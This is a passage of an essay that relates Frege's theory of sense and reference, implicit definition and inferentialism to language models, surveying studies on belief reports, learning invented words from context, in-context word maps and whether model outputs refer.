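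The official answers are debatable, which weakens the result. "She wants to meet the first person in space" can also mean that she wants to meet Gagarin, whatever she knows about him, with the description supplied by the speaker. On this reading, which philosophers call *de re*, replacing the description with Gagarin's name doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Wu and colleagues themselves expect that untrained people would probably judge such pairs equivalent. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) tested the two readings separately and found that the language models of the time were unreliable, particularly on *de re* cases.

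### "Do I believe that?"

Tests on later models mostly concern the other half of Frege's point, that a report can be true when the clause inside it is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examines how models handle belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

A study published in 2025 tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe". For beliefs of other people, as in "Mary believes", accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent. In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand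 truth*, Dolan (2025) reports that the newer models scored 95 per cent on other people's false beliefs and 62.6 per cent on the user's own.

The contrast makes it unlikely that the models were unable to interpret "believes that". The verb affects its clause in the same way whether its subject is "I" or "Mary", so a model that couldn't distinguish a belief from a fact should fail with both subjects.

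Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found a better explanation, which is that models often check whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They gave the first-person task to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using "believe" and 17 other expressions. On false claims, answers whose written reasoning made this mistake were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. For verbs like "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. In Frege's terms, the models treated the clause as if it still referred to a truth value, but mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

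Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models. *FANToM*, a harder test from 2023, measures whether a model can keep track of who knows what as people join and leave a conversation. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a sample of 174 of its question sets. Under the strictest scoring, which requires every answer about a scenario to be right, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, and people score 87.5. Some of the remaining gap may come from the test. In one conversation, a speaker greets Nina as Elena, and the official answer ignores the possibility that he has confused the two.

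The verb can also hint at whether the belief is true. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks…" than after "John looks in the…". Frege treated "fancies" as a special verb that implies the belief is wrong, but "thinks" seems to suggest this faintly too.

### What a right answer reveals about the vectors

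A model can answer all these questions without any word shifting from its reference to its sense. In the false-belief story, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket. Predicting where she'll look requires remembering the marble's earlier location, but the word "basket" can still refer to the basket. Models may also know the test, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that the reasoning of some models includes statements that they recognise it.

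Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B answers a simpler kind of question. In one story, a character fills a bottle with beer, another fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The vector for "beer" comes to include markers for the first character and the first object. At the end of the question, the model forms a pointer to the matching drink, then retrieves the drink itself. When the researchers copied the pointer from a second story, about tea, into the first, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The copied pointer led to the position of "beer", even though "beer" was not the right answer to either story.

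So the contextual vector for "beer" contains information that matters for beliefs. But this information is about who handled the drink and in what order, which is not part of the meaning of "beer" on any theory considered so far.

The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs either. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared false beliefs with out-of-date photographs and with copied lists in Python, which keep their old values when the original list changes. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads responded to all three kinds of mismatch with the current facts. Adding the typical change that an outdated photograph made in those heads shifted answers about beliefs towards the alternative location as strongly as adding the change taken from beliefs. Transfer was weaker in other directions, so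 some processing may also be specific to beliefs.

A test for opacity has to exchange two names for the same thing, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on models from 2025 or 2026. Even a perfect score would be ambiguous, because "Ateb" and "Aphla" have different input vectors, so a model can treat sentences 3 and 4 differently without any shift of reference. In this respect, vectors resemble senses more than references. One would instead have to explain how the model could treat the names alike in sentences 1 and 2 once it has learned that there is only one mountain.

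We can rule out a shift in the name's own vector when the name comes before the belief verb. In "Ateb has snow on its summit, or so the explorer believes", masking in a GPT-type model keeps "believes" from affecting the vector for "Ateb". If the model's output still correctly allows that the explorer may not believe this of Aphla, the model must be using the vectors of later words.

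## A new word known only from sentences

The explorers who named Ateb and Aphla had seen the mountain, but nobody has seen the number four, so Frege had to introduce it through sentences. A language model trained only on text has to learn every word this way. An invented word makes it easier to see how much sentences can teach. If you found "dax" only in the sentences "Susie learned to dax last winter" and "People dax on tall mountains where there's lots of snow", you would probably guess that daxing is skiing. But you already have the idea of skiing and only need to attach a new word to it. Frege wanted sentences to give us the number itself as well as the word for it.

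### Laying down sentences

An implicit definition lays down some sentences containing a new word and lets the word mean whatever makes them all true. Take the invented verb "glims" and these four sentences:

1. Ann glims Bea.
2. Bea glims Cal.
3. Nobody glims themselves.
4. If x glims y and y glims z, then x glims z.

The four sentences are consistent, because "is taller than" makes them all true if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal. Someone who has never seen the word "glims" can also draw conclusions from them, such as that Ann glims Cal. If we add "Cal glims Ann", sentence 4 implies that Ann glims Ann, which sentence 3 rules out. No relation makes all five sentences true, so the definition fails to give "glims" a meaning.

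Consistent sentences can still allow more than one meaning for the word. "Comes earlier in the alphabet than" also makes the four original sentences true, and so does "is older than" if the ages are in the right order. The sentences determine the pattern the relation must have, but not which relation it is.

Frege raised this problem with the mathematician David Hilbert, who had published axioms for geometry in 1899 and treated them as defining "point" and "line". Hilbert held that if axioms don't contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist. Frege replied in a letter of 1900 that he could not tell from Hilbert's definitions whether his pocket watch was a point. This is another case of the Julius Caesar problem. Most mathematicians have since sided with Hilbert, because in geometry the pattern is all they need, but people who use a word like "dax" usually want to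 talk about something in particular.

An inconsistency can also be hard to spot. Frege's law about extensions in the *Grundgesetze* looks very like Hume's principle:

the extension of F = the extension of G, if and only if the same things fall under F and G.

Logicians have since shown that Hume's principle is consistent if a standard theory of arithmetic is, but the law about extensions is inconsistent. Russell considered the concept of an extension that doesn't belong to itself, and asked whether the extension of that concept belongs to itself. Each answer implies the other. Frege had relied on the law in print for nine years before Russell wrote to him about the contradiction.

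As with "wowee", a language model's vector for "glims" doesn't show that the definition has succeeded. The evidence has to come from how the model uses the word, for instance whether it derives that Ann glims Cal or detects the contradiction.

### Learning "dax"

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models learn about a word from a few sentences in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*. They hid real words, such as "ski", behind a placeholder. The model received four sentences for each of four hidden words, then had to match a further sentence to the right word. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Small models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears in a year scored 72 per cent on one collection and 77 on another. Llama-3 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 71 and 78 with "dax" as the placeholder.

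The small models come unusually close to the literal reading of §62, on which a word means nothing outside a sentence. Every hidden word had the same placeholder and therefore the same input vector, so that vector could not distinguish skiing from baking. Wang and colleagues also removed the hidden words from the rest of the training text, although related forms such as "skiing" may have remained. What the models could do with a hidden word depended on the four sentences and on the other words they had learned. Llama had an easier task because "ski" had appeared many times in its training text, so it could recognise the word.

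A model could choose the right word from four just by linking snow with mountains, so Wang and colleagues also asked models to write definitions and new sentences. They found that training Llama on many such puzzles improved both.

A sentence can also consist almost entirely of new words. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that models can make sense of text whose content words are nonsense, for example by translating "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The grammar shows that dwushing is something one does to a zawk, but "He painted an old fence" fits the grammar equally well. As with the sentences about "glims", many readings are possible, and the model has to choose a likely one based on the surrounding text or on what people usually write.

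Newly coined words give a more natural test. *KoAGE* (2026) tested 13 commercial models on Korean coinages. Showing the models each word in use raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for institutional terms and by 20 or 21 points for the other two groups. Two thirds of the institutional terms are strings of nouns whose meaning is clear from their parts, which probably explains the smaller gain.

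A model can understand a new word without using it as speakers would. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but avoid "the asleep child". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could work out the meaning of invented words from earlier text, but did not extend this kind of restriction from familiar adjectives to invented ones. They may not have recognised the invented adjectives as the same kind of word as "asleep". Familiar words can also cause difficulty. According to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models generally find the rules of a made-up language harder when familiar words must take on largely new meanings or functions than when they keep some of their usual ones.

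### Old words on a new map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave familiar words new roles without defining them. They arranged 16 words, including "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They wrote out a long random walk over the grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The text did not mention a grid, and the model (Llama-3.1-8B in most experiments) had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

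To see how the model had arranged the words, the researchers averaged the contextual vectors from each word's recent occurrences and plotted the two dimensions in which the averages varied most. As the text grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the plot came to look like a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the plot, matching their positions on the ring.

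Park and colleagues measured the fit with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = the sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, so the energy is low when neighbours on the map have similar vectors. Suppose that "apple", "car" and "bird" stand in a row, and that each vector is a single number. If apple is 0, car is 5 and bird is 1, the energy is (0 − 5)² + (5 − 1)² = 41. If apple is 0, car is 1 and bird is 2, the energy is 2. In the experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict.

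The usual order of the days of the week was harder to displace. When the days were arranged on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main dimensions still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the next two. But once the model had seen enough text, its predictions followed the new order.

Park and colleagues relate their results to conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning is its role in thinking. But appearing next to "bird" in a random walk is a very limited role. Someone who read the whole text would probably say that "apple" still meant the fruit and that the text was a puzzle about word order. If so, the vectors changed a great deal while the meaning stayed the same.

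### Whether the model uses the map

The model might not need a map to continue the walk. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that it can copy earlier pairs of words. Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, pass information about each word on to the next one. Others, called induction heads, use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", they make "bird" more likely after the next "apple", and in a random walk this is always a valid step. Arditi disabled 32 heads at a time and measured how much probability the model still gave to valid neighbours:

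| Heads disabled | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 chosen at random from the rest | about 85% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% |

Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid, but removing the induction heads did not. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it, which gives neighbours something in common. Adding the average of its neighbours to each of 16 random vectors was enough to produce a grid. Arditi grants that this doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to emerge in the real model, where previous-token heads work from the start.

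*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the three dimensions that contained most of the grid lowered the probability on valid neighbours from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random dimensions made practically no difference. The model therefore uses something in those dimensions, though it still performs fairly well without them. On Arditi's account, they would also contain traces of the preceding words, so the drop doesn't show that the model uses positions on the grid to predict neighbours.

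Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think that Llama both copies pairs and infers the structure. When they mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same words for both, the vectors held both shapes in separate dimensions. They also took the vector at the last word of a grid text and put it into a ring text. The predictions shifted towards grid neighbours, including pairs that never occurred together in the ring text. This is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because the grid text was a long walk that would have contained most of those pairs, and a vector from a late layer could already hold neighbours the model had copied.

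The map would be more convincing evidence if a model could use it for something other than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked models to apply the rule to a new case. The Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models had the grid in their vectors but were right only about 40 per cent of the time on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could reason in writing first, did better with words on a line but failed on grids. Several generations of models have appeared since, and they may not fail in the same way.

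A stated rule works much better than a walk. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the normal week did not apply and gave them a scrambled order of days. They compared distances between the days' vectors with distances between the days in the scrambled and normal orders. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the scrambled order and −0.03 with the normal one. When the rule arranged the same days as a family tree, the vectors grouped them by generation. Smaller models did worse, and the vectors in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still followed the normal order.

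This is close to an implicit definition, since the prompt states how the days are related and cancels their usual relations. The larger models also used the stated order. When David and Fomin replaced the vector for one day with the vector for another, Gemma named the day after the substitute every time, following the scrambled order if the prompt had stated one and the normal order otherwise. It was much less reliable at counting several days ahead in the scrambled order unless it worked step by step.

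At the word "Monday" in the question, however, the vectors still reflected the normal week, and they shifted to the new order only towards the end of the sentence. The substituted vector probably indicated which day the question was about, and the model then applied the new order to it. So the prompt can give "Monday" a new role, and the model can act on that role, without the word's own contextual vector reflecting it.

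David and Fomin also arranged what they call meaning-free tokens, but these were everyday nouns such as "river" and "chair". The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens with a word that is new to the model.

### Whether "dax" stands for anything

A model could draw every right conclusion about "glims" and still not be talking about height, age or the alphabet. Externalists think that the history of a word's use, which lies outside the model, can settle what the word refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024, and *On the referential capacity of language models*, by Baggio and Murphy, summarises their argument. If ants happened to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they would have said nothing. If your friend Luke sent you the same words, he would have said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe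 Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has never met Peano, but his use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to the man. The texts that models learn from belong to such chains too, so "Peano" in a model's output may also refer to Peano.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) considered the harder case of a name that a model makes up. Much of what a model writes could inherit its meaning from human texts, as a photocopy does, but a new name for a new thing has no earlier human use to inherit a meaning from. They argue that one way to explain how such a name can refer is to suppose that the model has its own beliefs and intentions. They add that, on some theories of mind, very simple systems can have these.

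For externalists, two new words can differ in reference even if a model handles them equally well. A Korean coinage has a history among speakers, so it can refer to something the first time it appears in the model's input, while "zawk" has no such history. The vectors also need not show what a word refers to. Suppose people in two valleys write the same sentences about a blue-flowered herb they call "dax", but the herbs belong to different species. Identical training on either valley's texts would give identical vectors, yet the word refers to a different plant in each valley. The example is a variant of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, in which two communities use "water" for two different liquids.

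Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist conclusion for names and words for natural kinds, but they think it covers little else. "Democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that someone once named, and it's unclear what place "here" would refer to in a chatbot's reply. They also hold that "lion" refers to nothing by itself and that we can refer only with a phrase such as "that lion". This resembles the context principle, with a phrase in place of the sentence. But they also deny that a model's words refer at all, because only people refer. That is hard to reconcile with what they accept about names. It also weakens their own point that we can call a model's statement about Peano false only if "Peano" refers to him.

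*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* goes further and holds that words have no meaning on an occasion without a speaker's intentions. For example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. What she said seems false, so her intention decided which meaning "bat" had. Sita could also pass on someone else's remark without knowing which kind of bat they meant, and "bat" would then mean what that person meant by it. But a model's sentence usually has no single earlier speaker to get its meaning from.

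An invented word with only one use does not have this problem. But the paper also argues more generally that letters have meaning only through a convention, and that the speaker's intention settles which convention applies. "There is something in the boot" may be about a shoe in Canada and a car in Britain. The argument is convincing when several conventions could apply, but it is less clear what the speaker's intention would still need to settle when a community has only one use for a word.

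Vectors may resemble Frege's senses and lack reference, but at most they capture part of a sense, perhaps the part that someone could learn from descriptions. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) draws on Frege and Russell to interpret the vectors. By 1892 Frege allowed sense without reference. His example is "the least rapidly convergent series", which has a sense but refers to nothing, because for every convergent series another converges more slowly. Vectors can also distinguish "Ateb" from "Aphla", as senses do. But Frege held that sense determines reference, so two words with the same sense can't refer to different things. The names of the herbs in the two valleys share a vector but refer to different herbs, so the vector can't be the whole sense.

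### Starting from what one can infer

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom starts his account of meaning from inference rather than reference. He argues that to understand a sentence is to know what follows from it, what it follows from and what it excludes. Someone who understands "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" can infer that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. This view, called inferentialism, puts sentences before words because only sentences can serve as assertions, reasons or conclusions. A word's meaning is its contribution to these inferences, which one can find by exchanging one word for another in a sentence, much as Hodges does with frames. Pronouns and repeated names let people keep talking about the same thing from one sentence to the next.

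Frege had started from inference. In his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive form have the same conceptual content because the same conclusions follow from both. Stainton's examples still make it difficult to give sentences priority, since the phrase "From Spain", said of a letter, can also be a reason to expect a Spanish stamp.

Inferentialism has a clear advantage for an invented word, because you can learn that if Ann glims Bea and Bea glims Cal, then Ann glims Cal, without anyone pointing at anything. But inferences can fail to define a word, just as sentences can. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has two rules. From any sentence A, you may infer "A tonk B" for any sentence B, and from "A tonk B" you may infer B. Together, these rules let you infer any sentence from any other. For example, "Snow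 is white" yields "Snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", which yields "The moon is made of cheese".

Inferentialism suits language models because they learn words from their connections with other words, but models can still fall short of its standard. If the models tested by Lepori and colleagues had a grid in their vectors but could not reason with it, then by that standard the grid gave "apple" hardly any new meaning. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests inference more directly, by linking two invented words with a connective and asking what follows about them. Because both words are new, a model cannot succeed just by choosing the only unfamiliar one.

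Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, also tries to derive meaning from relations between symbols. John Searle had argued that a computer has syntax but no semantics, because it arranges symbols by their form alone. Havlík replies that even this requires the computer to identify each symbol and its position, which he counts as minimal semantic content. That seems too generous, since a lock responds to the shape of a key and the position of its notches without the key meaning anything. A model that draws the right conclusions from a new word offers a better case. Havlík also discusses Anders Søgaard, who thinks that models can acquire inferential meaning and, under certain conditions, reference, although learning from someone who points at things remains crucial.

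The main difficulty is that inference, as Brandom understands it, involves commitment. Someone who asserts that Ann glims Bea and that Bea glims Cal is committed to Ann's glimming Cal, and others may ask for reasons or point out a contradiction. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red has not made a claim, because it treats nothing as following from the squawk. A chatbot is closer to making one, since a user can object if it writes "Cal glims Ann" after the four sentences, and it will often correct itself. People's ratings during training also work somewhat like a community's corrections. But training a system to produce acceptable answers doesn't by itself make the system responsible for them.

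The task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does, so a model trained to predict the next word might still be committed to what it says. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the kind of reasoning some sceptics would use to deny this. A better reason for doubt is that commitments last, whereas a chatbot that tells one user that Ann glims Cal may tell another the opposite an hour later, with no record of the first conversation. If someone loses money by relying on what it said, they will complain to the company. A system that kept track of its claims, acted on them and withdrew them when they proved false would have a much stronger case for being committed to what it says about "glims".
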